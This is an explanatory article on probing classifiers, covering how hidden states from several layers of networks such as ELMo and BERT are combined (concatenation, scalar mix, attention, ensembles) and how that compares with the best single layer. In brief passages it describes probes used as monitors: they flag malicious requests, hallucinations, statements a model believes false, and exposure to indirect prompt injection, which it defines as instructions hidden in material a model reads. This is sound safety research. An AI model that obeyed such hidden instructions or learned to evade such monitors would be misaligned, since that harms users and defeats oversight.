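# Combining hidden states from many layers in probing classifiers

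## What is a probe, and why would it read more than one layer?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the internal activations of a larger neural network. The property might be the part of speech of each word, or whether a chatbot's answer is true. Training the probe doesn't change the larger network, which was trained earlier on a different task. If the probe predicts the property well, the activations carry information that correlates with it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it back to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

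Modern networks have many layers, so a researcher has to choose which to probe. The simplest probe reads a single layer. Others read several at once, which raises the separate questions of whether the extra layers make the probe more accurate and whether the way it combines them shows where the network holds its information.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one scheme splits "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples" (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019, *What Do You Learn from Context?*). The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new vector for each token, computed from the previous vectors of that token and the tokens around it.

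A hidden state is the vector that the network holds for one token after one layer, written $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $\ell$ running from 0 to $L$, the top layer. Layer 0 is the token embedding, which is looked up without using any context, so "play" has the same embedding in a sentence about baseball as in one about Broadway. (BERT, described below, adds codes for the token's position and for the sentence it belongs to, but nothing about the neighbouring words.) From layer 1 upwards, the hidden states for the two uses of "play" differ a lot. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a single fixed vector per word explains on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states, in every layer of the networks he examined.

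Much of the early work on combining layers used three networks, ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, all far smaller than the language models of 2026. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which has two recurrent layers that process a sentence one token at a time in both directions, above an embedding layer built from the characters of each word. BERT-base is a transformer, a network whose layers let every token draw directly on every other token. It has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. BERT-large has the same design with 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained both mainly by hiding some of the words in books and Wikipedia articles and having the network predict them. Counting layer 0, a researcher can use 3 hidden states per token from ELMo, 13 from BERT-base and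 25 from BERT-large.

In probing, the researcher freezes the network (or "encoder") and trains only the probe's weights. Developers usually fine-tune BERT instead, adjusting all of its weights to the new task. Fine-tuning would spoil a probe because it could add a property to the hidden states that they previously lacked. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) kept BERT frozen for this reason in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*.

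### What a probe's accuracy shows

Belinkov writes the network as $f$, its hidden states at layer $l$ for an input $x$ as $f_l(x)$, and the probe as a function $g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$, where $\hat{z}$ is the predicted property. The probe's score depends on the probe, the network, and the data used for each. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8, which we can't call high or low without something to compare it with.

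The most useful comparison is often a probe that has no access to context. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes to tag parts of speech on a standard newspaper corpus. The probe scored 97.0 with the best layer of BERT-base and 90.5 with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a score of 90 on this task is not evidence that the hidden states encode anything about the sentence. Other researchers compare against a network with random weights, and Belinkov notes that a probe can recover a good deal of information even from random features.

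Another worry is that the probe may memorise its training data. To control for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe again on random labels, so that it can only solve the task by memorising, as Belinkov describes. They define selectivity as the score on the real labels minus the score on the random ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while non-linear probes tended to have low selectivity even when they were accurate. This is the main reason so many researchers keep their probes small.

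A low score from a small probe is ambiguous, though, because either the hidden states lack the information or the probe is too weak to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations for ELMo by replacing the linear probe with two stronger probes of nearly equal size. One was a multilayer perceptron, which applies a non-linear function to each hidden state separately. The other contained a recurrent layer, so it could gather more context from the rest of the sentence. On detecting grammatical errors, the score rose from 29.4 with the linear probe to 47.5 with the perceptron and 48.9 with the recurrent probe, which suggests that the hidden states contained the information but the linear probe could not extract it. On a harder syntactic task, naming the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0. Because the recurrent probe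 scored well above the perceptron on this task, they concluded that ELMo's hidden states did not fully contain the information it requires.

A probe with a near-perfect score may still have learned something narrower than its name suggests. *False Sense of Security* (2025), a study of probes that flag malicious requests, reports that a probe on the hidden states of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, scored 99.6 on data like its training data but only 29.5 and 34.2 on two other collections of harmful requests. A property that a probe can read may also play no part in the network's own predictions. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained after the network and does not affect it.

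### Edge probing

Many experiments on combining layers use edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues designed so that very different linguistic tasks could use the same probe and the same score. The probe receives one or two spans (stretches of consecutive tokens) and predicts a label for the single span or for the relation between the pair. The name comes from treating each label as an edge in a graph over the sentence.

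The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. For example, in the phrase "eat strawberry ice cream", one span is "eat" and the other is "strawberry ice cream", and the probe has to output the role that the ice cream plays in the eating. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the hidden states of those four tokens.

The computation has a few steps. Let $\mathbf{h}_i$ be the vector for token $i$, whether it comes from one layer or from several layers combined. The probe first projects each vector down to 256 numbers, with separate weights for the two spans ($k = 1, 2$):

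$$\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)}\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{b}^{(k)}$$

A span can have any length, so the probe next averages the vectors inside it, using learned weights $a_i^{(k)}$ that sum to one over the span:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in \text{span } k} a_i^{(k)}\,\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)}$$

It joins $\mathbf{r}^{(1)}$ and $\mathbf{r}^{(2)}$ end to end and feeds the result to a two-layer neural classifier, which outputs a separate probability for every possible label. This classifier is more complex than a linear probe but still very small compared with BERT.

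The score is F1, which balances two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the labels assigned by the probe that are correct, recall is the share of the true labels that it finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose there are 120 true labels and the probe assigns 100, of which 90 are right. Precision is 0.90, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.82, which papers usually print as 82. Tenney and colleagues micro-average the score, which means they pool the decisions for all labels before computing it, so frequent labels count for more. F1 suits the design because it ignores the labels a probe correctly withholds. The part-of-speech task has 48 labels, so a probe that assigned none of them would still be right about almost all of them.

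The table shows four of the tasks, with the spans in bold. The last two columns give F1 scores from Tenney and colleagues for BERT-base, first for a probe on layer 0 alone and then for a probe on a weighted sum of all 13 layers.

| Task | Example | Correct answer | Layer 0 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The important thing about Disney is that it is a global **brand** | noun | 88.4 | 96.7 |
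| Dependencies | **Atmosphere** is always **fun** | "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| Semantic roles | **Mary** **pushed** John | Mary is the one who pushes | 75.4 | 91.3 |
| Coreference | The important thing about **Disney** is that **it** is a global brand | both refer to the same thing | 74.9 | 90.2 |

The researchers give the probe the correct spans, so these scores aren't comparable to those of a parser that has to find the spans itself. The gap between the last two columns measures the value of context, much of which is quite local. When Tenney and colleagues let a probe on ELMo's layer 0 see one neighbouring token on each side, it closed 72% of the gap between layer 0 and the full network, averaged over the tasks.

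### Why one layer may not be enough

A probe needs only one layer, but the top layer is a poor default because the best layer can depend on the task. Peters and colleagues probed ELMo's two recurrent layers separately. The first layer did better at part-of-speech tagging, with 97.3% accuracy against 96.8% for the second. The second did better at word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of "play" a sentence uses), with an F1 of 69.0 against 67.4. The differences are small, but neither layer was better at both tasks.

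In a follow-up study, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of ordering in recurrent, convolutional and transformer language models. In each, the embedding layer mostly reflected the form of words, the lower layers local syntax, and the upper layers longer-range relations such as coreference. Liu and colleagues tested seventeen tasks and found that no transformer layer was best for all of them. The best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle.

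The best layer also changes with the network. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to separate factual answers from hallucinated ones, which are fluent but false. The best single layer was 14 in a Llama model, 16 in a Mistral model and 18 in a Qwen model, although all three are similar in size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites work in which the intermediate layers of modern language models often gave richer representations than the final layer. Researchers who combine layers don't need to know the best one in advance.

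A second argument for combining layers is that the information a probe needs to label a span may be spread over several of them. Tenney, Das and Pavlick make this point against single-layer probes. To link "it" to "Disney", for instance, a probe might need both the identity of the pronoun, which is plain at layer 0, and the structure of the sentence, which emerges only in higher layers.

A signal can also be "spread" across layers in a weaker sense, with each layer repeating it. In the Qwen model that Lee and colleagues studied, probes on each of layers 17 to 21 scored above 0.93 AUROC on one dataset. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random factual one (0.5 is chance). Since each layer was nearly sufficient alone, the five layers seem to repeat one signal rather than hold different parts of it. Combining such layers can at most average out some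 noise, because a combined probe gains new information only when the layers hold different parts of the answer.

The remaining argument is that a network may not keep a property all the way to its top layer if its own task does not need it there. ELMo's top layer is trained to predict neighbouring words, so the part of speech of the current word matters to it only indirectly. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on three versions of ELMo. For each layer, they retrained the final classifier that predicts the next and previous words and measured how well it did. In the recurrent versions, higher layers predicted words better. Across all the versions, the layers that were better at predicting words were worse on the probing tasks. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a vector of fixed size has to give up general information to hold information specific to its own task, although the middle layers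 of the transformer version showed no steady trend. Their hypothesis would explain why a probe on the top layer alone can miss things that the network computed lower down.

### A better classifier or a map

These are all reasons to expect a more accurate probe. Peters and colleagues first combined ELMo's layers to improve accuracy on question answering and similar tasks, and a weighted sum of all the layers worked better than the top layer alone. Tenney and colleagues applied the same weighted sum to BERT, but they used the learned weights as evidence of which layers hold each kind of linguistic information. They concluded that BERT processes language in stages.

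The two aims call for different evidence. Someone who wants a classifier only needs to compare it with the best single layer on new data, whichever layers it relies on. Using the probe's weights to map where the information is requires a reason to believe that the weights follow its location, and good accuracy isn't enough. If two layers held the same information in the same form, a probe could rely on either and be equally accurate, so we could learn little from its weights about how the layers differ.

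The two aims also call for different probe designs. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) contrasts ordinary classifiers, which researchers build for high performance, with probes, which measure how easily a property can be decoded. A bigger probe suits the first purpose but harms the second, because it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden states contain. Lee and colleagues set out to build a detector. They select five layers by cross-validation, train one probe on each, and average the five predictions equally, so there are no learned layer weights to interpret. Efforts to map the network have met more criticism. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports that other researchers have heavily contested the view that BERT's layers work in stages, chiefly because it is unclear whether a probe finds a property in the network or learns it during training.

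## How are the layers combined?

Each method below starts from the same data, the $L+1$ hidden states that a frozen network holds for one token. To compare them, take BERT-large, which has 25 hidden states of 1,024 numbers per token, and a probe that answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the token is a noun. A linear probe on one layer $\ell$ computes the score

$$z = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} + b$$

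and answers yes when $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction, and the score measures how far the hidden state extends along it. With the bias $b$, the probe has 1,025 numbers to learn.

### Concatenation

Concatenation joins the 25 hidden states end to end into one vector of 25,600 numbers. A linear probe on that vector has a separate weight vector $\mathbf{w}_\ell$ for each layer:

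$$z = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \mathbf{w}_\ell\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} + b$$

This probe makes almost no assumptions about how the layers relate. For example, it can use one direction in layer 3 and an unrelated one in layer 20, and ignore the other layers. But it has 25,601 parameters to learn, about 25 times as many as the single-layer probe.

Researchers often concatenate only a few layers to keep the probe's input small. In the "cat" version of edge probing, the probe receives layer 0 joined to the top layer, or 2,048 numbers per token for BERT-large. Tenney and colleagues found that a weighted sum of all the layers scored higher than "cat", but "cat" leaves out every middle layer. In *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019) joined all 12 transformer layers of a multilingual BERT, which gives 9,216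 numbers per word. In preliminary experiments, a weighted sum of layers 4 to 8 consistently did better. They were building syntactic parsers with a trainable recurrent network on top of the BERT vectors, though, so a small probe might respond differently.

Before joining the layers, it helps to put them on a common scale, because hidden states in some layers are much longer vectors than in others. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes to detect statements that a language model believes to be false. One of their probes joins six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, after dividing each hidden state by its root mean square:

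$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{\lVert\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The resulting vectors all have a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, whichever layer they came from.

The joined vector is still very wide, so most designs shrink it next. Hollinsworth's probe learns a projection to 64 numbers per token, then classifies the text from the mean and covariance of those numbers over the tokens it reads. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes for a model that runs its stack of layers four times. The probes predict whether an answer is correct, using features from three layers on each loop. They standardise the features, reduce them by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which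 the data vary most, and classify the result with L2-regularised logistic regression.

PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't overfit them, but it can discard a low-variance direction that helps predict the label. This risk is realistic. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the direction separating factual from hallucinated answers accounted for less than 3% of the total variance.

L2 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss, behaves differently on a concatenation than on one layer. Suppose that $K$ layers hold identical copies of a vector. A single-layer probe with direction $\mathbf{v}$ pays a penalty proportional to $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$. The concatenated probe can get the same score by giving each copy the weights $\mathbf{v}/K$, for a total of

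$$K\cdot\left\lVert\frac{\mathbf{v}}{K}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}{K}$$

When layers mostly repeat one another, an L2 penalty is smallest if the probe spreads its weights evenly across them. A regularised probe on $K$ concatenated layers therefore ends up close to a probe on their average, and a given penalty setting restrains it up to $K$ times less than it would restrain a probe on one layer, so reusing a penalty tuned on single layers is likely to under-regularise the concatenation.

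### Selecting layers or neurons with a penalty

Other penalties set some weights to exactly zero, and so select a subset of the 25,600 inputs. The L1 penalty, or lasso, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and selects individual neurons (single entries of a hidden state). To look for informative neurons in any layer, a researcher can fit an L1-penalised probe to the standardised concatenation and rank the entries by the size of their weights.

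The group lasso removes whole layers instead. It adds the length of each layer's weight vector, without squaring it:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\lVert\mathbf{w}_\ell\rVert$$

The penalty can remove whole layers because it uses the length of $\mathbf{w}_\ell$, not its square. The slope of a squared penalty shrinks to zero as $\mathbf{w}_\ell$ approaches zero, so a squared penalty reduces a layer's weights without removing them. The slope of the unsquared penalty stays at $\lambda$ however small the weights get. A layer therefore stays at zero unless using it would reduce the training loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit of weight. The researcher still has to fit all 25,601 numbers, but the finished probe needs only the layers with nonzero weights.

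Both penalties select poorly among inputs that carry the same information. If two layers are exact copies, the group lasso penalty is the same whether the probe uses the first alone, the second alone or splits its weights $\mathbf{v}$ between them in any proportion, because $\lVert t\mathbf{v}\rVert + \lVert(1-t)\mathbf{v}\rVert = \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. If the layers are near-copies, small chance variations in the training sample determine which one is kept.

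Lee and colleagues found that neuron selection was unstable even within a single layer. A probe on 200 neurons chosen by an L1 penalty, about 5% of the layer, recovered 98.3% of the full-layer AUROC, but only 4 of the top 20 neurons were the same across cross-validation folds. A probe on 100 random neurons still reached an AUROC of 0.840. The signal was spread over many neurons, so many different selections could work well. Selection from 25 concatenated layers should be even less stable, because neighbouring layers nearly duplicate each neuron's information.

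### The scalar mix

Peters and colleagues introduced the scalar mix with ELMo. It adds the layers together, after multiplying each by one learned number:

$$\mathbf{m} = \gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\,\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{e^{\alpha_\ell}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{\alpha_k}}$$

Training adjusts the raw weights $\alpha_\ell$, one per layer, and the overall scale $\gamma$. The softmax on the right turns the raw weights into mixing weights $s_\ell$ that are positive and sum to one. For ELMo's three layers, raw weights of 0, 1 and 0 give mixing weights of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. For BERT-large, the mix $\mathbf{m}$ has 1,024 entries, as many as one hidden state, so any probe that fits a single layer also fits the mix. Mixing adds 26 parameters for BERT-large, 25 raw weights and one scale. The cumulative scoring used in later work on BERT applies the same formula to layers 0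 to $\ell$ only.

The scale $\gamma$ is redundant for a linear probe, because doubling $\gamma$ and halving $\mathbf{v}$ leaves every score unchanged. Peters and colleagues needed it for training because they fed the mix into larger task models alongside ordinary word vectors, whose values were distributed differently from ELMo's. In tests with only the top layer and no $\gamma$, the textual entailment model performed well below its baseline and the semantic role model failed to train.

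They also found that normalising each layer before mixing helped on some tasks. AllenNLP's *scalar_mix*, the layer-mixing module in a widely used language-processing library, offers normalisation as an option that is off by default. Layer normalisation usually rescales each token's vector separately, but the AllenNLP code, reproduced in Naver's *Source code for claf.modules.layer.scalar_mix*, computes one mean and one variance per layer over every number in the batch, apart from padding. This equalises the typical size of the layers but preserves differences in length between token vectors. It also makes a token's normalised vector depend slightly on which other sentences share its batch.

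In the same code every raw weight starts at 0 and $\gamma$ starts at 1, so the mix begins as a plain average, with a weight of 0.04 on each of BERT-large's 25 layers. Peters and colleagues sometimes added a penalty $\lambda\lVert\boldsymbol{\alpha}\rVert^2$ to the loss, which pulls the raw weights towards 0 and the mix towards that average. With $\lambda = 1$ the mix was effectively a simple average, while $\lambda = 0.001$ let the weights vary. The best values of $\lambda$ were 0 for question answering and coreference, 0.001 for entailment and sentiment, and 0.1 for named-entity recognition, which had a fairly small training set. At 0.1 the weights hardly moved during training. They also report that the named-entity score was insensitive to $\lambda$, so staying near the average helped only slightly on this small dataset.

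The parsing library SuPar regularises the mix differently, by dropping layers at random during training. It sets a dropped layer's raw weight to minus infinity, so its mixing weight becomes zero and its share goes to the remaining layers. This prevents the probe from depending on any single layer.

The whole procedure for a yes-or-no probe is short:

```
H = hidden states from the frozen network     # tokens × 25 layers × 1,024
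alpha = 25 zeros;  gamma = 1
v = small random vector of length 1,024;  b = 0

repeat until the validation loss stops improving:
    for each batch of hidden states X and labels y:
        s = softmax(alpha)
        m = gamma * (s[0]*X[layer 0] + ... + s[24]*X[layer 24])
        p = sigmoid(m · v + b)
        loss = cross_entropy(p, y) + lambda * sum(alpha^2)
        update alpha, gamma, v and b by gradient descent
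```

The layer weights and the probe's direction learn together, and each depends on the other. Differentiating the score with respect to one raw weight gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_\ell} = \gamma\, s_\ell\left(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} - \sum_{k=0}^{L} s_k\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(k)}\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between layer $\ell$'s reading along $\mathbf{v}$ and the average reading over the mix. A layer gains weight when its reading differs from that average in the direction that lowers the loss. Layers whose hidden states have large norms produce larger readings and so larger updates, which matters when interpreting the weights. Because the update is also multiplied by $s_\ell$, a layer whose weight has become small recovers slowly.

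The number of training steps also limits how far the mixing weights can move. Tenney and colleagues trained theirs jointly with the probe, using the Adam optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.0001. They halved the rate when the validation score stalled for 5 checks and stopped after 20 checks without improvement. On their smallest datasets, they checked every 100 steps. Adam typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 2,000 steps can move a raw weight by roughly 0.2. If one layer's raw weight rose by that much and the other 24 all fell by as much, its mixing weight would rise only from 0.040 to about 0.059. After a short run, flat mixing weights may therefore reflect their starting point more than the network.

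### A scalar mix is a restricted concatenation

Put a linear probe on top of the mix and multiply out:

$$z = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{m} + b = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} (\gamma s_\ell\mathbf{v})\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} + b$$

This is the formula for a probe on the concatenation, with $\mathbf{w}_\ell = \gamma s_\ell\mathbf{v}$. If we stack the layers' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$, with 25 rows and 1,024 columns, a concatenated probe can use any matrix at all. The scalar mix allows only

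$$W = \gamma\,\mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}$$

which is the outer product of a column of positive layer weights and a single direction. Every row is the same vector $\mathbf{v}$, made longer or shorter. A scalar mix must therefore look for the property in the same place in every layer.

Two of the mix's 1,051 parameters are redundant. Adding a constant to all 25 raw weights leaves the softmax unchanged, and multiplying $\gamma$ by a constant can be undone by dividing $\mathbf{v}$ by the same constant. The mix therefore has 1,049 degrees of freedom, compared with 25,601 for the concatenation. Any mixed probe can be written as a concatenated probe, so the concatenated probe can always fit the training data at least as well, and the mix can only do better on new data.

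The restriction also rules out subtracting one layer from another, because the mixing weights are positive and $\gamma$ has one sign for the whole mix. Suppose a label depends on whether some quantity rises or falls between two layers, and each layer stores it as a single number. Two tokens where it rises have the values (1, 2) and (9, 10). Two tokens where it falls have (9, 8) and (2, 1). A concatenated probe can subtract the first value from the second, which gives +1 for both rising tokens and −1 for both falling ones. No mix can separate the two groups. If higher scores mean "rising", (1, 2) has to score above (9, 8), but every positive weighting puts it below. If lower scores mean "rising", (9, 10) has to score below (2, 1), but every positive weighting puts it above.

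Differences between layers are natural to look for in a transformer because each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. The difference between two neighbouring layers is therefore roughly what the upper one contributed, which a probe on the concatenation can isolate but a scalar mix can't.

The restriction matters less when the probe has many outputs. With 48 part-of-speech labels, a linear probe on the mix learns 48 directions, so it can read nouns and adverbs from different directions, but all 48 share one set of layer weights. Edge probing mixes the layers before projecting the two spans, so both spans also get the same layer weights. When the probe links "it" to "Disney", it can't take the pronoun mostly from layer 0 and the name mostly from a higher layer. It gets a weighted sum of both layers for each word and has to separate out the information it needs. That works if the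 two kinds of information lie in different directions, though each layer's irrelevant content adds noise.

AllenNLP's layer normalisation divides each layer's row by that layer's standard deviation over the batch and shifts the bias, but the rows still all point along $\mathbf{v}$.

### Layer weights computed for each input

A scalar mix uses the same layer weights for every token. A more flexible probe calculates them afresh each time, usually with attention, the operation by which a transformer decides how much each token should draw on the others. In the simplest version, the probe learns a query vector $\mathbf{u}$ and gives more weight to layers whose hidden states line up with it:

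$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(x)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(k)}(x)}}, \qquad z = \mathbf{v}\cdot\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell(x)\,\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(x) + b$$

For BERT-large this takes 2,049 numbers, far fewer than concatenation needs. The probe can now use a low layer for a word whose label is obvious from its spelling and a higher one for a word that needs context. It is no longer linear in the hidden states, because the weights also depend on them. But each token's layer weights are still positive and sum to one, so the score, apart from the bias, falls between the lowest and highest of the layers' dot products with $\mathbf{v}$. This version therefore can't output a difference between layers either.

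Recent probes replace the single query with a small transformer. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe CLAP, a probe from 2025, as running a transformer encoder over the layers at one token position, with the layers as its input sequence. Their own largest probe, axial, processes layers and tokens together. It projects each hidden state to 256 numbers and passes the resulting grid through four blocks. Each block applies attention first along the tokens, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and then along the layers in both directions. The probe includes an extra learned vector alongside the layers and computes its score from that vector's output at the last token.

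Full attention over a grid of six layers and 1,000 tokens would compare 36 million pairs of positions in each block. Splitting attention this way reduces that to about 6 million. All six layers share one projection, since it has $256d$ weights for hidden states of size $d$, not $6 \times 256d$. Like a scalar mix, the axial probe therefore first projects every layer onto the same directions. A learned embedding for each layer and the later non-linear steps let it treat the layers differently.

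These probes are much larger than the others described so far in this section. For a Qwen model with $d = 3{,}072$, the axial probe has 7.09 million parameters and the early-fusion probe described under concatenation has 2.39 million. Six separate linear probes, one per layer, have 18,438 in total. Hollinsworth and colleagues could train the larger probes because they had about 153,000 labelled transcripts.

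### Separate probes with averaged outputs

The last method never combines hidden states at all. It trains an ordinary probe on each of several layers and averages their predictions:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell\in S} f_\ell\!\left(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(x)\right)$$

where $S$ is the chosen set of $K$ layers and $f_\ell$ is the probe on layer $\ell$. Each probe has its own direction, so the ensemble can look in different places in different layers, as concatenation does. Each also has only 1,024 inputs to fit, however many layers take part. Five such probes on BERT-large have 5,125 parameters.

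A probe trained on concatenated layers can learn to cancel an irrelevant quantity present in both layer 3 and layer 8, and so use the change between them. Separate probes for the two layers don't learn to do this, because neither is trained to offset the other. An ensemble of separate probes instead relies on each layer being informative alone and on the probes making partly different errors, which averaging can reduce.

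Combining layers also requires a rule for choosing them. In Lee and colleagues' tests of LayerMix, their five-layer detector, cross-validation picked a contiguous block of layers, and using three or seven layers instead of five changed AUROC by at most 0.002. Ranking layers by Cohen's $d$, which measures the distance between the average factual and average hallucinated hidden states relative to their spread, picked scattered layers and worked worse. Scoring every layer on 5,000 examples took about 30 seconds on one GPU, and training the final probes took 5 more seconds.

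Hollinsworth and colleagues train a probe on each of their six layers and average the probes whose training loss is below 0.6. A probe that always predicts 50% on a balanced dataset has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the cut-off removes layers whose probes do little better than guessing.

### Which methods suit a small dataset?

The table gives the size of each linear method for BERT-large and a single yes-or-no label.

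| Method | Inputs to each fit | Numbers to learn | Directions it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1,024 | 1,025 | one, in one layer |
| Scalar mix of 25 layers | 1,024 | 1,051 | one, shared by all layers |
| Attention with one query | 1,024 | 2,049 | one, shared by all layers |
| Layer 0 joined to the top layer | 2,048 | 2,049 | one per layer |
| Five separate probes | 1,024 | 5,125 | one per layer |
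| All 25 layers joined | 25,600 | 25,601 | one per layer |

The number of inputs matters because a linear classifier with $D$ inputs can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of up to $D + 1$ points, unless the points line up in some special way. A probe on one layer of BERT-large can therefore fit random labels on about a thousand tokens, and a probe on all 25 layers concatenated can fit them on more than 25,000. On a dataset of 5,000 tokens, the concatenated probe can reach perfect training accuracy whether or not the hidden states contain the property, so its training accuracy is not evidence that they do. A scalar mix adds only 26 parameters to the single-layer probe, which barely changes what it can fit.

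How the layers are combined matters more in edge probing, because its two projections down to 256 dimensions are large. For BERT-large, the projections have about 525,000 parameters in total when they read a scalar mix and 13.1 million when they read all 25 layers concatenated. The smallest dataset in the edge probing experiments, a set of hard pronoun problems, has about 1,800 training examples. A scalar mix avoids the 25-fold increase in parameters but still leaves far more parameters than examples, so Tenney and colleagues depended on early stopping to control overfitting.

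Regularisation narrows the gap between the methods. Neighbouring layers are similar, so a concatenated probe would have to put large weights on the small differences between them to memorise random labels, and an L2 penalty discourages large weights. Lee and colleagues found that the penalty helps even within one layer of about 4,000 entries. Averaged over three models and three datasets, a logistic probe scored 0.928 without regularisation and 0.952 with strong regularisation. A probe restricted to three directions beat one that used every entry when there were 200 or fewer training examples, but the full probe did better from 500 examples.

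*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests the effect of width most directly. It uses linear probes to detect whether a model has been exposed to an indirect prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the mean held-out AUROC across four choices of layer from 0.964 to 0.956. The lowest score fell from 0.948 to 0.921, while the highest was nearly unchanged, going from 0.972 to 0.971. The drop is small, and both probes used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so a wider probe with its own tuning might have matched the narrower one.

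## Does combining layers beat the best single layer on language tasks?

A probe that combines layers nearly always beats a probe on the top layer, often by several points. Its advantage over the best single layer is much smaller and depends on the network. In the largest published comparison, this advantage averages under a point for two transformers, about zero for BERT, and less than zero for the recurrent versions of ELMo. Early experiments mostly used the top layer as their baseline, which makes the method look better than it would against a well-chosen single layer.

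Combined layers can be compared with three baselines that are easy to confuse: the top layer, the best single layer, and a plain average of all layers. A gain over the top layer, which is fixed in advance, may only show that the top layer was a bad choice. The best-layer baseline requires training one probe per layer, picking the one with the highest score on validation data, and reporting its score on separate test data. A gain over this baseline is better evidence that the layers hold different information, or at least that their probes make different errors. A plain average gives every layer the same weight, so comparing it with a scalar mix isolates the benefit of learning the weights.

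### ELMo and its top layer

Peters and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons. They joined the ELMo vector for each word to an ordinary word vector and fed the result into existing task models, which had their own recurrent layers and were far larger than a probe. The tasks were finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph, judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and labelling semantic roles. The table shows scores on development data. The "near-average" column uses a strong penalty on the mixing weights ($\lambda = 1$), and the "learned weights" column uses a weak one ($\lambda = 0.001$).

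| Task | Without ELMo | Top layer only | Near-average of all layers | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 80.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Entailment | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Semantic roles | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Most of the improvement from ELMo comes from its top layer, which alone provides 3.9 of the 4.4 points gained on question answering. Combining it with the other layers using learned weights adds 0.5 points on question answering, 0.4 on entailment and 0.7 on semantic roles. These gains are consistent, but small enough for random variation to matter. When Peters and colleagues trained their entailment model with five random seeds, its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.17.

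The pattern was similar with CoVe, an earlier set of word vectors from a recurrent network that translates English into German. Averaging CoVe's layers raised entailment accuracy from 88.2% to 88.7% but improved semantic role labelling by only 0.1.

The ablation does not test ELMo's first recurrent layer alone, which would probably have been the hardest baseline to beat. Liu and colleagues later found that this layer outperformed a scalar mix on most of their probing tasks. The ELMo result therefore shows that a task model does better with all the layers than with only the top one, but not whether it needs more than one.

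### "Mix" and "cat" in edge probing

Tenney and colleagues compared two inputs to the edge probe, a scalar mix of every layer ("mix") and the concatenation of layer 0 with the top layer ("cat"). They tested both on BERT and on OpenAI's original GPT, a 12-layer left-to-right language model. Averaged over ten tasks, F1 rose from 83.2 with "cat" to 84.4 with "mix" for GPT, from 84.8 to 86.3 for BERT-base, and from 84.2 to 87.3 for BERT-large.

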